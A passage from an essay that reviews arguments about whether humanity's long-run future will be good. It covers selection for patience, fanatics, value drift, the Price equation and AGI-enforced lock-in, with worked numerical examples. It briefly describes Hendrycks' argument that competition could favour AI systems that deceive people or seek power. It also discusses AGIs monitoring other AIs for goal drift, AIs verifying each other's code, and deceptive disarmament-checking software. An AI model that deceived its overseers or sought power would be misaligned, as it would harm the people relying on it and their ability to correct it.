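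The model also contains no altruists. Every trader who survives in the market is saving for his own later consumption, which he can do because he never dies. The model therefore supports Christiano's claim that selection favours patience, under conditions that real markets only partly meet, but it gives no support to his further claim that patient people will be kind.

### Adding fanatics

In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Neil Crawford focuses on that further claim. He divides people who care strongly about the future into those who roughly share Christiano's values, called altruists here, and fanatics, whose aims Christiano would reject. The fanatics include religious fundamentalists, Nazis, Maoists and ethnic supremacists. They too have a vision of how the world should be and will take opportunities to bring it about.

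Crawford first applies the replicator equation to a population with only two groups. Altruists start at 1 per cent, and everyone else cares mainly about the near term. If altruists always spread faster, their share approaches 100 per cent, however small their advantage. Crawford writes that with a 10 per cent advantage they would reach 5 per cent of the population in 7 steps, but his equation gives about 16.5. The ratio of altruists to the rest grows as e^(0.1t), and it has to rise from 1:99 to 5:95, a factor of about 5.2. After 7 steps altruists would have only 2 per cent, and they would need an advantage of about 24 per cent to reach 5 per cent by then. The correction doesn't change where the process ends, but if a step is a decade, altruists need about 165 years instead of 70, which leaves more time in which some other group might overtake them.

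Crawford then adds fanatics. Altruists start at 1 per cent and spread at a rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2 per cent and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. With these values, the equation gives the following shares.

| Step | Altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 4.4% | 88.9% |
| 8 | 19.9% | 44.0% | 36.1% |
| 12 | 11.7% | 85.5% | 2.9% |
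| 16 | 3.9% | 95.9% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | under 0.1% |

At first the altruists do well, because almost everyone they compete with spreads more slowly. The fanatics overtake them between steps 5 and 6. The altruists' share peaks at about 20 per cent shortly after step 8, when the fanatics' growth has raised the average rate to 1.5, then falls almost to its starting level by step 20. The altruists had multiplied nearly sevenfold by step 4, so an observer at that point might reasonably have predicted that they would win.

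The result follows from the rates, which Crawford doesn't claim to know. He thinks it equally implausible that one fanatical group would always spread faster than altruists and that altruists would always spread faster than every fanatical group. In a case from his appendix that favours Christiano, altruists start at 5 per cent of the population and spread at a steady rate of 1.5. Ten fanatical groups start at 9.5 per cent each and take turns spreading at 2 while the other nine spread at 0.8. Some fanatical group is always spreading faster than the altruists, but each averages only 0.92 over a full cycle. After ten steps, altruists make up about 95 per cent of the population.

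At least some past fanatical movements fit this second pattern better than the first. Crawford cites Nazism in the 1930s and 1940s and Maoism in the 1960s and 1970s as ideologies that spread rapidly. The Nazis lost power after little more than a decade because they started a war they could not win. However, Crawford's model rules out lock-in until late in the argument. If lock-in is possible, a movement that spreads in short bursts needs only one to gain permanent control. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. This is good evidence that fanatics can gain great power and do enormous harm with it, but it doesn't show that their share of influence grows over centuries.

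The equation itself is also open to doubt. Blume and Easley object to models of learning in markets that use it without good reason, and suspect that theorists often choose it only because it is traditional in game theory. Values spread through argument, upbringing and force, and a single constant rate describes none of these well. It is safest to treat Crawford's figures as a counterexample to the claim that selection must favour patient altruists, not as a forecast.

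### Caution and boldness

A group's influence depends on how its members act as well as how many there are. Crawford suggests that altruists may understand the world better and cooperate more readily, which would give them more influence per person. But Crawford also argues that fanatics are more willing to seize power and silence opponents, so they could threaten the future without a large following.

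Crawford adds that altruists might lose influence even to people who care little about the future. Altruists hesitate to take radical steps because they know that such steps could affect enormous numbers of people, that they may misjudge the consequences, and that their own values might change on reflection. Someone with short-term aims may hesitate less, and may still affect the long-run future by accident. His example is Donald Trump, whom he considers probably short-termist, and whose decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement could have had large long-term effects.

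This is a fair criticism of the idea that only those who care about the future will shape it, but accidental effects differ from sustained control. A ruler who damages the climate for short-term reasons does not train successors to keep damaging it for a thousand years, and patient people can work to undo the harm if it is reversible. Doubt about one's values does not always require inaction either. Shulman suggests that probes could carry an order to obey instructions sent after them, which would let altruists claim resources quickly and decide later how to use them. But caution becomes a serious handicap when an opponent can take an irreversible step first.

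Finally, Crawford argues that altruists might fail even if they had the future to themselves. They might build an artificial general intelligence that did not share their values, give it values they would later reject, or come into conflict with aliens. He concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign a precise probability to the future being good. This conclusion seems too strong as a reply to Christiano, who claims only that one tendency is fairly robust, but it is a good reason to distrust any prediction that rests on that tendency alone.

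### Patience without kindness

The Nazis hoped for a Reich that would last a thousand years, so they too cared about the distant future. Christiano's own reasoning implies that selection would not have disfavoured them for their cruelty if they had planned as well as their rivals. They planned badly, and one might hope that cruelty and poor judgement usually go together. Blume and Easley's result gives some reason to think that poor judgement is a disadvantage, but this would not hold back a patient tyrant with good judgement.

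Suppose that people now devote 90 per cent of their influence to near-term aims, 8 per cent to kind long-term aims and 2 per cent to cruel ones. If selection removed the near-term aims and left the ratio of kind to cruel aims unchanged, kind aims would end with 80 per cent of influence and cruel aims with 20 per cent, ten times their present shares. That future might be much better than the present, because people would spend far more on the welfare of others. It might also contain far more deliberate cruelty, because cruel people could use resources that now go to near-term selfishness.

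Patience could also change the ratio if it is more common among some kinds of people than others. People who would sacrifice their own comfort for a distant goal may include unusually many idealists, and idealists may be unusually kind or unusually fanatical. Christiano judged this from his impressions of the people around him. Testing his claim requires knowing what people who save, plan and organise for the distant future want to achieve, and whether those aims can persist despite random drift and any direct selection against altruism.

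## The case that competition and drift will replace present values

Patience helps an altruist only if her successors still want what she wanted, and several writers on the distant future expect that they will not. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the researcher Guive Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. By definition, such a world differs greatly and persistently from what the most powerful actors would have chosen if they could, though it need not be bad.

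Present values could disappear in at least four ways. Competition might remove values that put their holders at a disadvantage. Each generation might copy the last one's values imperfectly. Values might change at random, or influence might pass to people who hold different ones. Writers often call all four value drift, but a remedy for one may not work for another.

### Competition against costly values

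Assadi's main historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their communities grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably have refused the change. But Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across continents, so nobody could refuse it on behalf of humanity.

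The shift from foraging to farming is good evidence that competition can override people's wishes about how to live. It is weaker evidence that competition can override kindness, since farmers presumably went on loving their children and hating their enemies much as foragers had.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways competition might change these deeper dispositions, which it presents as possibilities rather than forecasts. In the first, people can copy their minds into computers. Minds that worked all the time could earn more than minds that also made friends, told jokes and listened to music, and so could pay for more copies of themselves. Bostrom suggests that humans may have evolved some of these pastimes as effortful displays of their good qualities. If minds could prove their abilities with less effort, selection would stop favouring the displays. In the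 second scenario, minds replace more and more of their own parts with efficient standard modules, until the economy contains a great deal of intelligence but no conscious beings.

Hanson makes a firmer prediction in *On Evolved Values*. Evolution has so far given humans a tangle of habits and desires that led to descendants in past environments. He argues that a creature facing many different environments would do better with one simple, abstract aim, to have more descendants, and could work out how to pursue it in each. He applies this to artificial as well as biological descendants, and to communities that reproduce as units. Someone who builds a useful bridge at the expense of her own lineage helps civilisation now but leaves fewer successors inclined to build bridges. Hanson later added that there may be many equilibria, including some where maximising reproduction also serves other values,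 but he thought it might be hard to keep a civilisation in one of those.

Rich societies seem to be an exception, because they do many things that put them at a disadvantage. For example, Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He gives two reasons why such freedom may not last. First, people now live far above subsistence, which leaves them a surplus to spend as they like. But growth cannot continue indefinitely on fixed resources. At 2 per cent a year, an economy would multiply by about 10^86 in 10,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once growth stopped, population might catch up and use the surplus. Second, technology now changes too fast for selection to find the institutions best suited to any one level of it, but this would no longer be true if technology stopped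 changing.

Dan Hendrycks applies similar reasoning to artificial intelligence in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection requires variation, some retention of traits between generations, and differences in how well variants spread, and he expects AI systems to meet all three conditions. Competing companies and armies would adopt the systems that benefited them most, including systems that deceived people or sought power. The argument's weak point is that developers choose what to copy, as dog breeders do, so selection could also favour obedient and harmless systems. The outcome depends on whether buyers can detect bad behaviour and whether those who tolerate it gain an advantage.

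Competition threatens kindness more when being kind is a greater disadvantage. An altruist who puts off her good works, as Christiano suggests, is held back little by her aim in the meantime. But being conscious, playful or sympathetic is different from having an aim, because a mind that deleted its capacity for sympathy to save resources could not simply take it up again after the competition. It would have to leave itself an instruction to restore the capacity, and still want to follow that instruction later.

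### Selection and transmission

An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 separates changes that come from who leaves successors from changes that come from what those successors inherit. For a value that people may hold more or less strongly, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × d)/w̄

Here z is how strongly a person holds the value, z̄ is the average of z in the present generation, and Δz̄ is the change in that average by the next generation. A person has w successors, who may be children, pupils or copies, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if people who hold the value more strongly tend to have more successors. The difference d is the average z among a person's successors minus the person's own z, and E is the average over the present generation. The first term measures selection and the second measures transmission.

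Suppose half of the people in a society are altruists (z = 1) and half are not (z = 0). Altruists have 1.8 children each on average and the others have 2.2, so w̄ is 2. The covariance between z and number of children is 0.5 × 1.8 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.1. Dividing by w̄ shows that selection lowers the altruists' share by 5 percentage points. If 10 per cent of the altruists' children then abandon altruism, the final share depends on how many of the other children adopt it.

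| Other children who become altruists | Selection | Transmission | Altruists in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 points | −4.5 points | 40.5% |
| 10% | −5 points | +1 point | 46% |
| 20% | −5 points | +6.5 points | 51.5% |

In the last case, altruism spreads even though altruists have fewer children. Kindness could therefore survive low fertility among kind people, provided they kept persuading other people's children to adopt it. The danger is greater for minds that copied themselves exactly, because conversion would then be rare and selection would almost entirely determine which values lasted.

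The equation is an accounting identity, so it cannot be used to predict anything without the rates. Its selection term also does not distinguish advantage from luck. If an earthquake happened to kill more altruists than egoists, the covariance would be negative even though altruism had not harmed the people who held it.

### Losses in copying

Small errors in transmission can add up to a large loss even without any selection. Suppose that each generation keeps 99 per cent of a value, meaning that one in a hundred of those who would have inherited it does not, and that nobody else takes it up. At 25 years each, 400 generations take 10,000 years. The share that remains is then

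0.99^400 = 0.018

which is under 2 per cent. If each generation keeps 99.99 per cent, about 96 per cent remains after 10,000 years. But after a million years, or 40,000 generations, even this much better rate leaves under 2 per cent.

The calculation makes the strong assumptions that losses are independent and that nothing corrects them. People sometimes rediscover a value that their parents gave up. If 1 per cent of holders lose the value in each generation and 0.5 per cent of everyone else acquires it, the share of people who hold it settles at one third. Selection can also offset these losses. If holders have 10 per cent more successors than others, a loss of 1 per cent per generation still leaves about 89 per cent of the population holding the value indefinitely.

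People also learn from more than one teacher. Suppose that each child observes three adults chosen at random, fails to notice the value 1 per cent of the time in an adult who has it, and adopts it if at least two of the three seem to have it. A society in which everyone begins with the value will keep it above 99.9 per cent for as long as the rule lasts. But if fewer than about 52 per cent of adults hold the value, it declines each generation until it disappears. Copying the majority therefore protects common values, whether or not they are kind, and makes it harder for a value to recover from a large shock.

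The reason to doubt independence is that a large shock, such as a conquest or a new ideology, may lead a whole society to drop a value at once. If this has a 1 per cent chance of happening in each generation, the value again has a less than 2 per cent chance of lasting 400 generations. The average loss is the same as before, but a sudden collapse, unlike a slow decline, gives people no time to notice and respond.

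In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on an AI that rewrites itself. Yudkowsky argues that if every rewrite carries a small, independent risk of going wrong, at least one of a billion rewrites will almost certainly go wrong. With a risk of one in a hundred million per rewrite, for example, the chance of avoiding every failure is about 1 in 22,000. He concludes that such a system would need to prove its changes correct. Tomasik doubts that this will be feasible for the opaque learning systems that seem most likely. Like Brauner and Grosse-Holz, he expects values to drift faster in digital minds than in human brains, unless someone works hard to prevent it.

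### Culture without selection

Hanson has more recently worried about too little selection rather than too much. *Our Big Oops* argues that cultural evolution keeps a society's norms useful only if there are many different cultures, failures die out, and norms and circumstances do not change too fast. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease often eliminated those whose norms worked badly. Hanson thinks that a single elite culture now dominates the world, that wealth and peace keep unsuccessful cultures alive, and that people admire activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to survival. Norms can therefore drift in harmful directions, and the example he finds most plausible is low fertility.

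Hanson expects small religious groups with high fertility to take over eventually. The Amish, who now number about 400,000, have been doubling every 20 years. Fifteen more doublings would make them about 13 billion by the 2320s. But a group can keep growing this fast for three centuries only if nearly all of its children stay and the rest of the world leaves it alone, and both become less likely as it grows. Hanson does not expect these groups' values to last either. He thinks the groups would become rich and peaceful and form a new world culture, whose values would also drift.

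Part of the change Hanson describes is a random walk, in which norms wander with no tendency to revert. The rest is a return to older human nature. He suggests that farming societies suppressed the habits of foragers, and that wealth is bringing some of them back, including leisure, democracy and promiscuity. If he is right, these inclinations survived roughly 400 generations of farming, the same number as in the example of losses in copying. That would count against the claim that cultural drift alone will erase human values, but only while something as stable as human genes preserves the underlying dispositions.

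Some values may also survive because they are useful. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a reply to Hanson, says he expects future societies to discard even his own commitment to seeking the truth once innovation slows and poverty returns. The reply objects that truth-seeking is useful enough for people to keep, and that those who want to protect it could build something like monasteries. Kindness towards partners and neighbours might likewise survive because it makes cooperation easier. Kindness towards animals or powerless digital minds doesn't have this benefit, so usefulness protects it much less.

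It is also unclear whether cultural drift is bad for anyone except the declining culture's adherents. A commenter in the discussion *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that people regret the loss of a culture because they value what it preserves, and that they value those things because they are members of that culture. Hanson answers in *Our Big Oops* that lineages that fail to survive cannot achieve anything else in the long run. That gives people a reason to want their own values to be adaptive, but not a reason to prefer whichever values are adaptive.

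### Shifts in influence

Influence can change hands even if nobody's values change. Tomasik discusses Christiano's argument that such shifts would be smaller if machines copied values faithfully. Someone who owned 1 per cent of the world's wealth might then keep 1 per cent as the economy grew. Tomasik replies that some people would invest in the next Google and others in the next Pets.com, an online shop that failed in 2000. Wars and revolutions also destroy or redistribute property, and he notes that almost every political institution that once looked robust has fallen. Christiano accepts the point about investments and says his argument implies only that each share would stay the same on average.

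Random shifts in influence make the future much less certain, but they don't change the expected balance between kindness and cruelty, which matters for whether the future will be good. Suppose that kind people have 80 per cent of all influence and cruel people have 20 per cent, and that from now on only luck moves influence between them. Each side's expected share stays the same. If the process goes on until one side has everything, kind people have an 80 per cent chance of being that side.

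Tomasik thinks many shifts would not be random. Coalitions may form against a group because it is strong, or because others hate what it stands for. He observes that Germany's losses in the Second World War resulted partly from the Nazis' atrocious values. There, other countries' response worked against cruelty, but a coalition could equally form to suppress concern for a despised minority.

Hanson applies the distinction between individuals and populations to AI. Engineers might store an AI's values in a small, protected part of the system, so that they stayed fixed while the rest changed. He still expects the values of such AIs as a group to drift, because even if each AI's values were copied perfectly, competition and shifts in influence would change which AIs had power.

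### The mammal and its tail

Tomasik asks readers to imagine a small mammal 50 million years ago that can read and do science. It studies its ancestors since the extinction of the dinosaurs and finds that mammals' tails have been getting longer. (Tomasik made up this trend and does not know whether anything like it occurred.) The mammal might predict ever longer tails, just as people today see a few centuries of decreasing cruelty and widening moral concern and predict a compassionate future. Tomasik expects both trends to be minor details in the long run. He thinks our descendants will be as different from us as we are from those mammals, and that anyone who believes "this time is different" has the burden of proof.

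The story illustrates the risk of extending a trend without knowing its cause. If a certain habitat had favoured long tails, the trend would have ended when that habitat disappeared. The growth of moral concern may likewise depend on wealth, peace or literacy, and we need the historical data on value change to determine how steady that growth has been.

But a trend can end without the trait disappearing. If the mammal had instead predicted that its descendants would have hair, feed their young on milk and feel pain, it would have been right about humans 50 million years later. Care for offspring has lasted too, and it may be one of the origins of wider sympathy. The story is therefore a better reason to doubt that moral progress will continue than to doubt that some kindness will survive. But milk and parental care lasted because they kept helping mammals reproduce, and a mind that reproduced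 by copying its own files would not need to care for its young.

People can also try to influence what their successors value, whereas the mammal could do nothing about its descendants' tails. Tomasik doubts that this makes the present special. He appeals to a generalised Copernican principle, which says not to assume that one's own position is privileged. Life has existed on Earth for billions of years, and it would be very surprising if this century's creatures were the ones whose values lasted for billions more. He compares the belief that they are to the belief that one is the smartest person alive, which is nearly always false.

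How surprising it would be for our generation to fix its values permanently depends on whether earlier generations could have done the same. If all 12,000 generations in humanity's roughly 300,000 years had been equally likely to do so, ours would have a 1 in 12,000 chance. But earlier generations had no technical means of fixing values, and Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* treats extremely stable institutions as a real possibility once artificial general intelligence exists. If such means arrived within decades, the people alive then would have a far better chance than any of their predecessors. If they took another 10,000 years to arrive, about 400 generations of drift would come first, and Tomasik's conclusion would seem close to right. He thinks values may eventually become permanent, but only after changing so much that people today would find them almost completely alien.

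### Coordination against competition

The main reply to this case is that a civilisation that understood these pressures could agree to stop them. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could do so by changing incentives, for example through taxes and subsidies that let minds with worthwhile lives compete against those that only work and multiply. Assadi identifies three conditions and thinks a civilisation would need to meet at least one of them to escape an evolutionary future.

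The most obvious way to restrain competition is a world government, which could ban practices that are advantageous but harmful. No state has ever ruled the whole world, though political units have grown from bands of foragers to superpowers, and this trend might continue until there is a single state. A world government would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, competition could resume with nearly all of the future still to come.

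Separate powers might instead coordinate without a common ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited licences, divided the sea into numbered fishing spots, drew lots for them and moved one spot along each day. They monitored and enforced the system themselves. States have also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These cases are encouraging, but fishers can see who has taken their spot, and replacing a refrigerant costs a country little. An agreement not to create minds more competitive than existing ones would demand much more of its members, and a single secret violator could gain a great deal.

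Trust is the main difficulty. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60 per cent of what they dispute. But the second cannot be sure that the first, now stronger, will not demand the rest. Bostrom and Shulman have suggested that adversaries might jointly build machines to enforce their treaties. As a warning, Assadi cites a 2015 contest to write software for checking nuclear disarmament that looked honest but secretly cheated. The winning program would have accepted an object containing very little fissile material as a warhead. Some writers expect advanced AIs to solve the problem by showing each other their code. Assadi is not convinced, because AIs that resemble today's learning systems may understand their own code little better than people understand their brains.

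The last of Assadi's conditions is a strong advantage for defence, which would let a group ignore its competitors but would also protect cruel societies from kind ones. Before farmers had good ships, hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans could keep their way of life. The expansion of the universe may give groups of galaxies similar protection in tens of billions of years, but a society that wanted to use it would have to compete successfully until then and still remember what it was competing for.

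Assadi combines the conditions in a lower bound. The probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where each probability assumes that the previous conditions have also failed, and all of them assume that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. Someone who gives each failure a 50 per cent chance must accept a probability of at least 12.5 per cent. Someone who gives each a 20 per cent chance gets a bound of only 0.8 per cent. The true probability could be much higher in both cases, because a world government might exist and do nothing about competition, or might act too late. The formula shows how confident one would have to be to dismiss an evolutionary future, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how likely one is.

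Coordination might also redirect selection without ending it. Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values* that if a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who were best at winning its approval. A government that stopped evolution would avoid this, but he fears that its civilisation would slowly rot, and he does not think stopping evolution is worth that risk. Someone who cared more about kindness than about growth might accept a good deal of stagnation to preserve kindness.

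Assadi is cautious for other reasons. If competition controls history, deliberate attempts to stop it are less likely to work. A world government might also become a tyranny, and Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable, because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with and its rulers no rival to keep up with. The power needed to protect kind values from competition would protect cruel ones equally well, so much depends on who holds it when competition ends.

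## How values could be preserved for very long periods

Values have always changed, but some writers think that advanced technology could end the change. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in one slot. Tomasik compares it to a golf ball that rolls about until it drops into a hole, though he adds that it might never find a hole and that something might knock it out again. They agree that a long record of change doesn't prove that change will continue, and differ mainly over how easily anyone could stop values from changing.

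### An institution that keeps its original aims

The most detailed account is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. They call a feature of the world locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in world can still change. For example, if a constitution guaranteed elections for ever, the government could still change.

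Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. A year earlier, the writer Holden Karnofsky had admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, that no in-depth report supported his own case for such stability.

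The institution would have to store its values without loss. A written statement is not enough, because readers reinterpret it, as judges have reinterpreted the US Constitution. But an AGI could act as the interpreter, and its neural weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are a digital file that people can copy exactly. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, who helped frame the Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court what it means.

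Suppose that ten sites each hold a copy of the file, that each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, and that the operators replace failed copies every year from a good one. They lose the file only if all ten copies fail in the same year, which has a probability of

0.01^10 = 10^−20

The chance of losing the file over a billion years is about 1 in 100 billion. A chain of parents and children who each pass on 99 per cent of a value preserves it far less well, because no child can check their copy against the original. The weak assumption in the estimate for the file is that copies fail independently. If a war or a software fault has a one in a million chance each year of destroying every copy at once, the file has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years and practically no chance of lasting a billion. Preventing disasters that would destroy every copy therefore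 matters much more than adding copies.

The institution must also act on the values it stores. Developers would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give it the power to do so. The AGI might govern directly, or every military and police AI might obey the constitution, refer unclear cases to the AGI, and watch for attempts to build armed systems with other loyalties. All of this assumes that developers can reliably give an AGI the goal they intend, because perfect storage would also preserve a mistaken goal.

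The enforcing systems would learn from experience, which could gradually change their goals. To catch such changes, the operators could periodically reload the original AGI and use it to check the others. Tomasik objects that a less intelligent system may be unable to verify a more intelligent one. The original might also be little help with problems its makers never imagined, just as Madison would need a lot explained to him before he could rule on satellites. A regime could avoid the problem by forbidding its systems to develop beyond what the original could check. A regime without competitors could accept this limit, but Tomasik expects competing AGIs to face pressure to improve quickly, even if their goals become less reliable.

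Defence against rivals is therefore part of preserving the values. This is easiest if a single country, company or alliance is dominant. Otherwise, a country could still bind itself to its values, which would last as long as it kept its share of world power. Two countries could also have AGIs enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify that the other's armed systems would comply with it. MacAskill thinks future methods for reading neural weights would make this verification possible in principle. Assadi's example of the disarmament software that cheated while appearing to comply suggests it would be hard in practice.

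### Fewer causes of change

Besides enforced constitutions, MacAskill describes mechanisms that remove ordinary causes of change, such as death. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, or to train an AGI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely if outsiders had left it alone. But exact copying guarantees agreement only about other-regarding aims. If a man wants power for himself, each of his copies might want to be the one in charge.

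Rulers could instead design future subjects who want to obey. MacAskill points out that a dictator with such subjects would need no surveillance, because they would sincerely support him. Free societies might also entrench their opinions by designing successors who share them. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. Moral progress may likewise depend on new people whose views nobody has fixed beforehand. Adults might also alter themselves. A zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and social pressure might lead ordinary people to give themselves a permanent hatred of whatever their community condemned.

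The power to design minds could speed up change as well as prevent it. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the series in which the essay appeared, observes that small modifications could make humanity unrecognisable if each encouraged further ones in the same direction. If every generation made its children slightly more obedient than itself, the result might be a wholly submissive population that no generation had wanted. To keep values fixed, designers would have to copy an agreed original instead of making slight improvements on themselves.

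A commenter on MacAskill's own summary of the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, argues more generally that technological, economic and demographic change causes much of the change in values, so values will change much more slowly once these processes slow down. This seems plausible, and MacAskill also expects upheavals to become rarer as people learn to foresee disasters and run out of major technologies to discover. But slow change can still add up. If values changed at a ten-thousandth of their present rate, a billion years would bring as much change as 100,000 years would now. Norms may also drift without any outside cause, as Hanson fears.

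MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the future's value, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover. The reply accepts his reasons for thinking that such events could have very lasting effects, but finds no evidence that anyone can predict whether the effects would be good. For example, immortal rulers might learn from their mistakes and become far wiser than mortal ones. This objection is strongest against mechanisms that could preserve any values, good or bad, and weaker where we have some reason to expect a particular sort of person to use them.

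### From ten years to a billion

Rulers could start with temporary control and keep extending it. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can count on only ten years in power. They use those years to secure the next twenty, then those twenty to secure the next forty, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*, after the speed a rocket needs to escape Earth's gravity.

Whether the process succeeds depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. With a constant 10 per cent risk in every decade, a regime has less than a 0.003 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. If the risk is instead 10 per cent in each of the lengthening periods, the regime needs to survive 27 periods to last a billion years, and its chance is

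0.9^27 = 0.058

or about 6 per cent. If the risk also halves from one period to the next, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the chance of never losing power is about 81 per cent. Past regimes certainly tried to make themselves safer, but they had nothing that could keep reducing the risk like this. MacAskill's argument needs AGI to supply it.

If he is right, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology to hold power for ever. He thinks it may even have passed already, because the founders of the United States may turn out to have fixed some liberal values for a very long time if the US reaches superintelligence first and the resulting world order enforces those values.

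### Owners and their machines

Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion by considering property. It starts with a deliberately simple model, in which each year's resources produce the next year's and whoever controls the resources controls what they produce. In this model, once patient investors own almost everything, all holdings grow at the same rate, so each owner's share of the total stays fixed.

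The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had no such predictable effect on the present. Christiano's explanation is that people are the most important resource, and that nobody who owns resources today can control the people of tomorrow. He expects machines that do human work to remove each of these obstacles.

| Why a share of influence fades today | What machine workers might change |
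|---|---|
| Each generation only partly shapes the values of the next | Owners choose the values of new machines |
| Most income is wages, so 1% of capital earns about 0.3% of world output | The owner of 1% of the machines also earns 1% of the income from labour |
| Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes | Machines may gain political representation and vote for the values they share with their owners |
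| Owners die, and their managers have slightly different aims | An exact copy can manage the property indefinitely |

Christiano calls the conclusion plausible but very far from certain. One strange implication is that wealth could buy voters, since anyone who built more machines would add supporters to the electorate. He also warns that the transition might move much of the world's influence to machines with alien values.

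Even if the model is right, the shares that last are shares of wealth, which are very different from shares of the population. Suppose that half of humanity owns 2 per cent of all capital and lives mainly on wages. If cheap machines pushed wages below subsistence and the shares of capital then stayed fixed, the values of that half would guide the use of only 2 per cent of capital, apart from anything the other half chose to give them.

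Tomasik doubts that the shares would stay fixed. Investors could avoid unequal returns by all buying a slice of the whole market, but some opportunities are not for sale to everyone. Very young companies take money from only a few people, and the college friends of a future president gain influence that no fund could offer. Christiano's argument that luck leaves each expected share unchanged answers this objection, but it is weaker against political upheaval, because revolutionaries choose whom to dispossess. Tomasik notes that the French and Russian revolutions redistributed the ruling class's wealth without sending either country back to the Stone Age, so machine intelligence might continue to advance through a revolution, and perhaps faster in a war. In a comment quoted by Tomasik, Christiano concedes that machines would not prevent hostile coalitions either.

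The economic argument therefore depends on property rights lasting, but it doesn't explain why they would. An AGI-enforced constitution might protect them, in which case the shares would stay steady only as long as the constitution remained in place.

Tomasik also questions whether there will be a single goal to preserve. An advanced civilisation may be a society of many interacting systems, like an economy or an ecosystem. Even one human brain contains competing impulses whose strength rises and falls. If a society's aims emerge from these interactions, nobody can store them in a protected file, and a world government's aims would change with the population it governed. A government might try to give every mind the same values, and Tomasik thinks this would be easier with digital minds, whose rebellious impulses it could edit out. But that would destroy the mixture of values instead of preserving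 it. He also doubts that asking humans to approve every major decision would work, since they would have to judge a galaxy of computations they could not understand.

### What happened to endowments

Charitable endowments are an older way of using money to carry out a dead person's wishes, and their history shows what machines would have to overcome to do the same. In medieval England, rich people endowed chantries, where priests sang masses for the founders' souls. In 1547, under a Protestant government, Parliament abolished the chantries and the Crown took their property. The founders had provided for priests and income, but could not protect either from a state that rejected their religion.

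Changed circumstances can defeat a purpose even when nobody opposes it. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young married tradesmen who had finished an apprenticeship, and asked that the funds run for 200 years. They did, and had grown to several million dollars by 1990, but apprenticeship had declined long before and few borrowers fitted his description. In such cases, courts in England and the United States often redirect the gift to a purpose close to the original, which requires someone to guess what the donor would have wanted.

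Staff can also change a foundation from within. Henry Ford II resigned as a trustee of the Ford Foundation in 1976, complaining that its work showed little appreciation of the capitalism that had paid for it. The foundation still had his grandfather's money, but the people in charge of spending it had different ideas about how to use it. This is the problem of imperfect managers in Christiano's account, and exact copies would be an obvious remedy.

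Outsiders sometimes improve a founder's purpose. The merchant Stephen Girard, who died in 1831, endowed a school in Philadelphia for poor white orphan boys. It admitted its first black pupils only in 1968, after years of protest and litigation. A manager who shared Girard's values exactly, and whom no court could overrule, would have kept them out. These cases are too few to show how often endowments follow their founders' wishes, but the failures have recognisable causes. AGI could in principle remove most of those causes, though it could also remove outsiders' ability to correct a founder's purpose.

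### Concentrated power

Because the same tools could preserve almost any values, much depends on who gets them first. MacAskill expects an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid acceleration of progress as AI takes over the work of improving AI, to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest, even if its early lead is small. The reason is that growth would be faster than exponential. Take a simple case in which each country's growth rate is proportional to its size:

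dx/dt = x²

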